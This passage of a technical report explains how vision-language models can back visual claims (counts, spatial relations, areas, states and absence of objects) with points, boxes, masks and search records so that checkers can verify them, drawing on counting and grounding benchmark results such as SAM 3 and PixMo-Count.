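Cutting the photograph into tiles and adding up the counts is a poor alternative. When Jia and colleagues tried this with overlapping tiles, objects on the borders were counted twice. For photographs averaging 6.0 objects, the average answer was 9.9.

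### Is the total based on the points?

Deitke and colleagues trained versions of Molmo to count in different ways and tested them on PixMo-Count, their set of photographs containing 2 to 10 objects. The version that gave only a number was right 80.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 86.3% when the model pointed before giving the number, but fell to 77.6% when it pointed afterward. With the right number of points in random places, accuracy was 76.3%, so the gain didn't come just from writing a longer answer.

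Models that haven't had this training may gain little. When Jia and colleagues tested nine models, tagging clearly improved only one on PixMo-Count photographs, and it made several worse at counting dots. So the reason to ask most models for points is that someone can check them.

The total a model states may also differ from the number of points it gives. In *Getting to the Point*, Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to point and then count on synthetic images with up to nine objects, and tested them on images with 10 to 18. Qwen2.5-VL 7B stated the right total for 46% of the images but gave the right number of points for 95%. In roughly 6% of cases, the number of points was right although at least one point was wrong.

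For these models, counting the points would usually have been more accurate than relying on the stated total. Molmo was an exception, as its stated totals were about one percentage point more accurate than its point counts. In the tagging experiment, when models gave an answer that differed from their own tags, the answer was usually closer to the truth. When the marks don't support the stated number, either could be wrong, so the mismatch is best treated as a reason to look again.

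A match between a model's count and its points is weak evidence that the count is correct, because the model may be counting its own points. When Alghisi and colleagues gave their trained models the correct points but replaced the image with a black one, accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. When they removed one point, accuracy fell by more than 80 percentage points.

### Counting scores

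Two common counting tests are CountBench and the harder PixMo-Count. The table shows the percentage of answers that were exactly correct, with figures taken from several sources. These include *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *WeVisOne-VL* (2026), which describes a model that counts by drawing boxes.

| Model | Source | CountBench | PixMo-Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-72B | Deitke and colleagues, 2024 | 91.2 | 85.2 |
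| Molmo-72B | Carion and colleagues, November 2025 | 92.4 | 88.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Carion and colleagues, November 2025 | 92.4 | 78.2 |
| SAM 3 | Carion and colleagues, November 2025 | 93.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | *Molmo2*, January 2026 | 90.8 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5 | *Molmo2*, January 2026 | 90.8 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | *Molmo2*, January 2026 | 96.1 | 90.0 |
| Molmo2-8B | *Molmo2*, January 2026 | 93.7 | 88.5 |
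| WeVisOne-VL | *WeVisOne-VL*, October 2026 | – | 89.6 |

Small differences between scores mean little, since Gemini 2.5 Pro has two PixMo-Count scores more than 4 points apart, and Deitke and colleagues warn that details of an evaluation can change a result by up to 10%. The Molmo models also trained on similar images from the same collection.

Wrong counts tend to be close to the correct number. SAM 3 miscounted the objects in 13.8% of the PixMo-Count images, and its average error over all images was 0.21 objects, so its wrong counts were off by about 1.5 objects on average. An overseer would rarely notice such an error from the number alone.

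Good scores on 2 to 10 objects don't carry over to crowded images. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 92% of a sample of 90 PixMo-Count images, but on 51% of the photographs with 8 to 80 objects. WeVisOne-VL's accuracy fell to 40.4% on MixCount, where the target is mixed with other objects.

### Boxes for large objects, points for small ones

*Count Anything* (Lei, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combines two counters in one model. The first draws boxes, which suit large, well-separated objects because each box shows how far its object extends. But it has only 200 candidate boxes per image, and detectors of this kind tend to miss or merge tiny objects. The second counter scores a dense grid of positions and returns points, so it can handle a crowd of small objects without finding their edges. But it has no outline to show when two points lie on the same large object.

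The two counters often find the same object, so the software removes duplicates. For each box, it finds the point inside nearest the center. If the box contains no points, the software adds one at its center. Otherwise it keeps either the box's center or the nearest point, whichever has the higher confidence score. It keeps all other points in the box, since they may be on separate objects.

This rule can still count one object twice. If the second counter puts points on both the rim and the handle of the red mug, the software removes only one of the three predictions and counts the mug as two. The Decoder's *New AI model called "Count Anything" does exactly what it says* reports that in very dense scenes it is hard to tell whether two predictions mark the same object.

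Lei and colleagues tested the model on everyday photographs, satellite and microscope images, and pictures of agricultural crops. Its average error was 9.3 objects, compared with 13.3 for the point counter alone and 22.9 when the software kept every prediction from both counters. SAM 3's average error was 25.8, but it hadn't trained on this collection. Training on it reduced the average error of an older model, CountGD, from 55.9 to 13.2.

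Count Anything's final answer contains only points. An overseer would do better to keep the boxes as well, because two points inside the box around one large mug are an obvious reason to check for a duplicate.

### One mug that appears twice

Suppose the kettle is shiny and reflects the red mug. A model puts one point on the mug and another on its reflection, and claims there are two red mugs. Each point is on something that looks like a red mug, and the points are far apart, so a checker who looks at one crop at a time may accept both.

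Current models often make this kind of mistake. *PhysCount* asks several questions about the same photograph, such as how many cats are visible and how many cats there really are. The best of 40 models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered every question in a group correctly only 13.4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra managed 3.4%, and people averaged 96.0%. This is a strict standard, because each group has about seven questions. But Lu and colleagues also found that models were better at counting appearances than at working out which appearances showed the same object.

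Their annotators handled reflections by giving each appearance of an object its own point and all of those points the same identity. A model could do the same, labeling the points on a mug and its reflection "mug 1". The overseer would then count identities instead of points, and the checker could test whether the two points show the same mug.

### Relations need one frame

Separate crops of the red mug and the kettle can't show that the mug is on the left. If someone swapped the two objects in the photograph, the crops would look the same.

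Showing that one object is to the left of another takes at least two points in the same image. Boxes are safer for wide objects, because a point can be anywhere on them. Suppose the kettle's box runs from (680, 250) to (830, 430) and the right edge of the mug's box is at x = 500. All of the mug is then to the left of the kettle. Once a recognizer has confirmed both objects, a text-only judge can compare the coordinates without seeing the image. A person may prefer a single crop from (400, 250) to (830, 430), which contains both objects.

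Even with correct coordinates, the claim can be false if the photograph is mirrored or if "left" means left for someone standing behind the counter.

Claims that the mug touches the kettle, or is in front of it, need more detail. Masks show whether the outlines meet and can show which object hides the other, but outlines can meet in a photograph even when the objects are a meter apart. Depth estimates could help, although even Molmo 3's aren't fully reliable.

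### Area needs masks

A box can be a very poor guide to how much of the image an object covers. The diagonal cable described earlier has a box of 360,000 pixels, 30 times the size of the red mug's. But the mug covers 9,600 pixels, more than twice the cable's area of about 4,200.

If two objects have boxes of area B₁ and B₂ and fill ratios f₁ and f₂, the ratio of their areas is

$$\frac{A_1}{A_2}=\frac{f_1B_1}{f_2B_2}$$

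Boxes are enough to show which of two objects is larger if each object fills at least half of its box and one box has more than twice the area of the other. For closer comparisons, or for a claim that milk covers a quarter of the counter, the checker needs two masks.

Accurate masks can still support a false claim about real size. A mug twice as far from the camera as an identical one covers only about a quarter as many pixels. A mug's mask is also smaller when a kettle hides part of the mug.

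### States

To check a claim that milk has spilled, the checker needs a crop with enough of the surroundings to show that the liquid is lying on the counter. A point on the white liquid isn't enough, since the milk could be in a shallow bowl. A mask also shows how far the liquid has spread. Even if the crop is accurate, the claim is false if the liquid is white paint.

Some states involve change. A single photograph can't show that a puddle is growing, so that claim needs two photographs taken at different times, with a mask of the puddle in each.

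### Claims and formats compared

Most of the recommendations in the table rest on argument rather than experiments. The recommendation for counting claims has the most experimental support, but those experiments tested how well models count, not how well checkers judge the same claim with different marks.

| Claim | Least evidence | What more detail adds | Correct evidence, false claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
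| There is a red mug on the counter | One point | A wider crop can reveal a mirror or window | The mug is only a reflection | Argument; experiments show that models struggle with reflections |
| The mug is red | A crop of the whole mug | A mask measures how much is red | A white mug is under a red lamp | Argument; an experiment shows that models can find the right object and get its color or pattern wrong |
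| The label says "sugar" | A crop of all the text | A wider crop shows what the label is on | None for the words, but the jar may contain salt | Argument; the experiment with overlapping pieces is indirect support |
| There are 20 mugs | One point per mug | Boxes or masks expose duplicates, and identities link reflections | Two points show one mug and its reflection | Experiments on points and reflections; argument for using boxes or masks to find duplicates |
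| The mug is left of the kettle | Two points in one image | Boxes show the full extent, and masks show contact | The photograph is a mirror image | Argument |
| The mug covers more of the image than the cable | Two masks | Distances allow a comparison of real sizes | None for area in the image, but the larger-looking object may just be closer | Geometry |
| The milk is spilled | A crop of the liquid and its surroundings | A mask shows how far it has spread | The liquid is paint | Argument |

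## How can a model show that something is not in the image?

One point on the red mug is enough to show that there is a mug in the kitchen photograph. But no single point, box, mask or crop can show that there is no knife, because a knife could be anywhere in the photograph. A checker who has looked at 99% of it without finding one still can't rule out a knife in the rest.

### Hard to prove, easy to refute

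Computer scientists study a similar asymmetry. Suppose someone asks whether any of 100 numbers add up to exactly a million. If some do, listing them proves it, and anyone can check the sum. If none do, there may be no proof much shorter than going through an enormous number of combinations. Problems whose yes-answers all have short, easily checked proofs form a class called NP, whose definition doesn't require such proofs for no-answers.

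A photograph is far easier to search than all those combinations. A person could look over the kitchen photograph in seconds, but the only complete proof that it shows no knife is the photograph itself, which the overseer can't see or doesn't have time to inspect.

A false denial is easy to refute, though. If a model denies that there is a knife in the image and an opponent marks one with a point, a checker only has to look at that spot. Debate can therefore in principle handle claims about a whole image, because the opponent does the searching. An opponent's failure to mark a knife is evidence that there is none only if the opponent would probably have found one.

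Many claims imply that something is not in the image, even when they are worded positively. "There are exactly three mugs" means that there are at least three, which three points can establish, and that there is no fourth. "All the mugs are red" implies that no mug is another color. "The red mug is the leftmost mug" implies that no mug is farther left, but checking this only requires searching the strip to the left of the red mug, which is 40% of the photograph.

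When a model says that something is not in an image, it has no object to mark, but it can mark the area to search. If it says there is no knife on the counter, a mask of the counter shows the checker where to look. A model reading a chest X-ray can box a nodule it finds, but if it finds none, a box around both lungs would only show which area the claim covers.

The claim also needs to be limited to objects that are visible and large enough to recognize. "No knife is visible" is still true if there is a knife in a closed drawer, and nobody could recognize a knife 3 pixels long. A checker can test a claim such as "No knife longer than 20 pixels is visible."

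### Models often mark something anyway

Benchmarks use a rejection rate to measure how models handle absent objects. This is the share of requests for something absent that a model answers without marking anything. *WeVisOne-VL* gives rates for several small models on three tests. RefCOCOg-Rej changes descriptions from RefCOCOg so that they no longer fit anything in the image. PR-Bench and Tencent's own test, WeRef-Bench, mix requests for present and absent objects. The table shows the rates as percentages.

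| Model | RefCOCOg-Rej | PR-Bench | WeRef-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeVisOne-VL-4B | 67.4 | 52.6 | 96.4 |
| WeVisOne-VL-2B | 50.2 | 37.0 | 92.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.5 | 7.1 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 18.8 | 10.8 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.2 | 8.3 | 70.7 |
| LocateAnything-3B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 73.0 |

Even the best model marked something for almost half of the absent objects on PR-Bench. Far larger models such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 aren't in this comparison and may do much better. LocateAnything can answer that an object is absent, and it usually did on WeRef-Bench but almost never on the other two tests. So an overseer can't assume that a model will decline to mark an absent object just because its format allows it to.

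In one of Tencent's examples, the request is for a person in a white shirt and red shorts. Nobody in the image wears both, but two other models still drew a box. Models that produce masks make the same mistake. On Ref-ZOM, a segmentation test that includes requests with no target, WeVisOne-VL-4B rejected 86.0% of those requests, while Youtu-VL rejected 1.3%.

A low rejection rate for absent objects is mainly a reason to distrust a model's boxes rather than its "None" answers. WeVisOne-VL-4B rejects 52.6% of absent objects. Suppose, for illustration, that it also wrongly answers "None" for 5% of objects that are present. A "None" is then about 10.5 times as likely when the object is absent as when it is present, but a box is only twice as likely when the object is present as when it is absent. If presence and absence were equally likely beforehand, an overseer should be 91% confident that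 the object is absent after a "None" and 67% confident that it is present after a box. However, a checker can resolve doubts about a box by looking inside it, while a "None" doesn't show them where to look.

A model that always answered "None" would have a perfect rejection rate, so an overseer also needs to know how often a model reports that something is absent when it is in the image.

Training a model to reject a request requires images in which the requested thing is absent, and these are hard to collect. *WeVisOne-VL* points out that changing "red car" to "blue car" doesn't produce a request with no target if the image also contains a blue car. An object detector that finds nothing may have missed the object. Tencent's process therefore checks each candidate against the whole image.

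### One score for the whole image

SAM 3 estimates separately whether something is in an image and where it is. It has 200 internal queries, each of which can propose one object. Recognizing an object may require context from the whole photograph, whereas outlining it requires attention to one place, and Carion and colleagues argue that these demands conflict. They added a presence token whose only job is to estimate whether the requested thing appears anywhere. For the request "knife", the score of candidate i is

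$$P(i\text{ is a knife})=P(i\text{ is a knife}\mid\text{a knife is present})\times P(\text{a knife is present})$$

The last factor, the presence score, is the same for every candidate. If it is 0.4, a candidate that scores 0.95 on the first factor gets 0.38 overall. Carion and colleagues ignore candidates with an overall score below 0.5 in their tests, so a presence score under 0.5 rules out every mask in the photograph.

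A calibrated presence score is more informative than a bare "none". If the score is calibrated, then among many images that score 0.1, about 10% should contain the object. The overseer can check this on images with known answers, but a score calibrated for everyday photographs may not be calibrated for X-rays or screenshots. The score also doesn't show where a missed object might be.

The measure on which SAM 3 scored 0.82 and people 0.94 is a correlation between the answers and the truth:

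$$\text{correlation}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here, if the object is present, any mask counts as a TP and no mask counts as an FN. If the object is absent, any mask counts as an FP and no mask counts as a TN. The mask doesn't have to be in the right place, so if the model is asked to find a knife that is in the photograph and masks a spoon instead, that still counts as a TP.

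The correlation also doesn't show how often a denial is right. Suppose 150 of 1,000 photographs contain a knife, and a model masks something in 140 of those and in 50 of the other 850. Its correlation is 0.80, and 98.8% of its denials are right. If half the photographs contained a knife and the error rates stayed the same, the correlation would rise to 0.87, but only 93% of the denials would be right. An overseer therefore needs both error rates and a rough idea of how common the object is.

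### Training on things that are almost there

Adding the presence token raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.82 in one comparison. The hard negatives described earlier made a much larger difference. The table also includes two versions that Carion and colleagues trained with intermediate numbers of hard negatives.

| Hard negatives per image | Correlation | F1 for masks when the object is present |
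|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 62.4 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 62.9 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 62.4 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 62.8 |

Most of the gain came from the first five phrases per image, while F1 hardly changed.

To find hard negatives, the developers start with something in the image, such as a gray Siamese cat. Software looks up related concepts, such as "tabby cat" and "Chihuahua", and a language model suggests others that look similar. The software keeps a phrase only if SAM 3 produces a mask for it that largely covers the original object. The phrase then needs checking, because there might be a tabby elsewhere in the image. For a kitchen with a metal spatula, "knife" could be a good hard negative.

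Other systems tested on SA-Co/Gold in 2025 also show that recognizing absence and outlining objects are separate skills. DINO-X had a higher F1 for masks than a version of OWLv2 (55.2 against 42.0), but a lower correlation (0.38 against 0.57). Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 46.1 and the lowest correlation of the three, 0.29.

People don't always agree about whether something is absent from an image. Carion and colleagues compared annotations on images that had three sets of them. The correlation was 0.87 between two randomly chosen sets and 0.99 between the two most similar sets for each phrase. In one case, the annotators disagreed about whether a vehicle was a Jeep. An overseer can reduce such disagreements by specifying what a phrase covers, such as whether a butter knife or a pizza cutter counts as a knife.

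### Is anything missing?

The SAM 3 paper uses the term "exhaustivity verification" for checking whether any object that matches a phrase was left without a mask. The same check works for "exactly three mugs", where it tests whether the image contains a fourth mug besides the three with masks, and for "no knife", where there are no masks and it tests whether the image contains any knife.

The AI verifier for this check chooses one of six answers and gives each a probability. To get a presence score from it, Carion and colleagues show it the image without any boxes and use

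$$\text{presence score}=1-P(\text{nothing is missing}\mid\text{no boxes})$$

If the verifier is 90% confident that nothing is missing, the presence score is 0.1.

Replacing SAM 3's own presence score with this one raised SAM 3's main score by the 7.2 points reported earlier. Less than half of that gain came from recognizing absence better. The correlation, one of the two factors in the main score, rose from 0.82 to 0.86, which would have added only about 2.6 points by itself. Most of the rest came from better results on images that did contain the object. The presence score affects every candidate, so a more accurate one also helps the right masks pass the 0.5 cutoff.

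The benefit depended heavily on the type of request. For phrases with attributes, including altered ones such as "red rose" for an image of a pink rose, the correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.91. In very crowded scenes it fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.88. An overseer might therefore use such a verifier to check the claim "there is no blue mug", but look for a better method to check "there is no knife" in a photograph of a packed market stall.

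The AI verifier agreed with the majority of human annotators 81.1% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a single human annotator. Some disagreements may not be about absence, because the answer also depends on whether people could mask any missed objects separately or the objects were too crowded together. The verifier needs a few thousand examples to match people in a new field.

When this verifier answers that something is missing, it doesn't mark what is missing. An overseer would benefit from also asking for a point, because a checker could then confirm the objection quickly.

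### A knife under the towel

Suppose a knife is on the counter, with a dish towel covering the blade and only the wooden handle visible, and the model answers that there is no knife. The table compares what a checker could do with different kinds of evidence.

| Evidence for "no knife" | What a checker can do with it | How the knife could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| A bare "none" | Search the whole photograph | The checker trusts the answer and doesn't search |
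| A presence score of 0.3 | Decide whether a search is worthwhile | The overseer treats anything below 0.5 as a "no" |
| A record of what each part of the photograph contains | Reinspect particular parts | The record lists the handle as a wooden stick |
| The objects most like a knife, with reasons for rejecting each | Look at each object | The handle isn't on the list |
| A failed search by a second model, rewarded for finding a knife | Test the second model on other photographs | The second model misses the handle too |

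The last three take more work to produce than a score, but each can lead a checker to a specific place.

### A record of the search

A search record could look something like the grid of queries in PinGround, by Li and colleagues. The software queries a model at each point of a ten-by-ten grid, with the points 100 units apart on a scale of 0 to 1000. The model should answer "None" if no matching object's center is within 100 units of the point. If it returns a box, the software queries it again at four more closely spaced points, with a limit of 50 units.

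In the kitchen photograph, the red mug's center is at (450, 450), which is one of the grid points. If the model followed the rule perfectly for the request "red mug", it would return the mug's box at that point and its four closest neighbors, and "None" at the other 95. The software would then ask at 20 finer points, and the model would return the box at four of them. The full record would contain nine boxes and 111 "None" answers, and the software would merge the nine boxes into one.

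For the request "knife", a model that missed the handle would return 100 "None" answers, and the search would end without using the finer points. The denial would get less scrutiny than the mug did. This makes sense for Li and colleagues, who built the method for speed, but an overseer who wanted a record that an object is absent could run all 400 finer points anyway.

A hundred "None" answers are also weaker evidence than they appear. Away from the edges of the image, an object's center is within range of only two to five of the 100 points, about three on average, so the model will miss the knife if just those few answers are wrong. Every query uses the same encoding of the photograph, so if the model mistakes the handle for a stick at one point, it will probably do so at the others. If each of three answers had a 10% chance of missing the knife, the chance that all three miss it could therefore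 be close to 10%, compared with 0.1% if the errors were independent.

Each "None" is still an unsupported claim, because the answer contains nothing that a checker could compare with the photograph. The model doesn't zoom in on the area around the point. It learned to give these answers from examples, including eight "None" points for each training request whose target was absent.

A more useful record would describe what is in each place. The overseer's tool could cut a 200-by-160-pixel tile around each of the 100 points and have a separate recognizer list each tile's contents. At one image token per 28-by-28-pixel patch, the tiles would take up to 4,800 tokens, about 4.6 times as many as the whole photograph. The tiles would overlap, but this does no harm when searching for just one object. A checker could then compare an entry such as "towel, wooden stick" with its tile.

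If the recognizer wrongly reported a knife in 1% of tiles, an image of a kitchen without knives, split into 100 tiles, would still produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time, assuming independent errors. These alarms are easy to check because each one identifies a particular tile. Missed knives are harder to find. If a knife's handle is visible in four of the 100 tiles, a person who rechecks ten at random has about a 35% chance of seeing it. Spot checks can show how accurate the tile entries usually are, but they can't establish that a particular knife is absent.

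### The closest thing to a knife

A model can support the claim that an image contains no knife by marking the objects that look most like a knife and naming each one. For example, it might label the object at (300, 410) a spatula. A checker can test that label by looking at that point, just as they would test a claim that something is in the image. If the object is a knife, the claim that there is no knife is false.

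SAM 3 could help produce such a list. Carion and colleagues note that a user who already knows that an object is in the image, for example when counting, can set the presence score to 1. An overseer could do the same without knowing whether the image contains a knife. The candidates would then keep their individual scores, and the highest-scoring ones would be the most likely places for a knife if there were one. The scores shouldn't be treated as probabilities here, because SAM 3 learned them only from images that contained the requested object. They may still rank the candidates well enough for a checker to inspect the top ten.

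This list is better if it comes from a different system than the one that made the denial. A model that doesn't recognize the handle as part of a knife may leave it off its own list, and a careful explanation of why three spoons aren't knives could then make the false denial more convincing. If SAM 3 ranks the handle highly and the model's list omits it, the overseer knows to check the handle.

### Rewarding someone for finding the knife

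The remaining option is to have a second model or a person search for a counterexample. One confirmed knife refutes the claim that the image contains none. How much a failed search supports the claim depends on how good the searcher is at finding knives that the first model missed.

Suppose that after the model's denial there is still a 10% chance that the photograph contains a knife. If the searcher finds 70% of the knives that the model misses but finds none here, the chance falls to 3.2%. If it finds only 20% of them, the chance falls only to 8.2%. A searcher's overall success rate can overstate how well it finds these missed knives, since a knife that one model misses is probably hard for others to find too. To measure its success rate on missed knives, the overseer needs photographs in which people found a knife after the first model had denied there was one.

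The reward also has to suit how the model will be used. When Tencent trained WeVisOne-VL to handle requests for absent objects, the model earned 1 if it marked nothing and 0 otherwise. This teaches a model not to mark absent objects, which is useful when nobody checks its answers. Li and colleagues based their rewards on F1. If an image contains one matching object, adding a false box to the correct one lowers F1 from 1 to 2/3, while missing the object lowers it to 0. If the image contains no matching object, a single false box lowers F1 from 1 to 0.

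If a checker will review everything a searcher finds, the searcher can report objects it is less sure of. It should get a reward for each knife the checker confirms and a small penalty for each false alarm, so that it reports a handle that might belong to a knife but doesn't box every spoon. The size of the penalty should depend on how much effort a check takes.

The same arrangement works for the claim "exactly three mugs". A checker first confirms that the three marks are on different mugs. The overseer's tool then grays out those mugs, and the searcher looks for a fourth. The tool should use masks, because graying out a whole bounding box could hide part of another mug.
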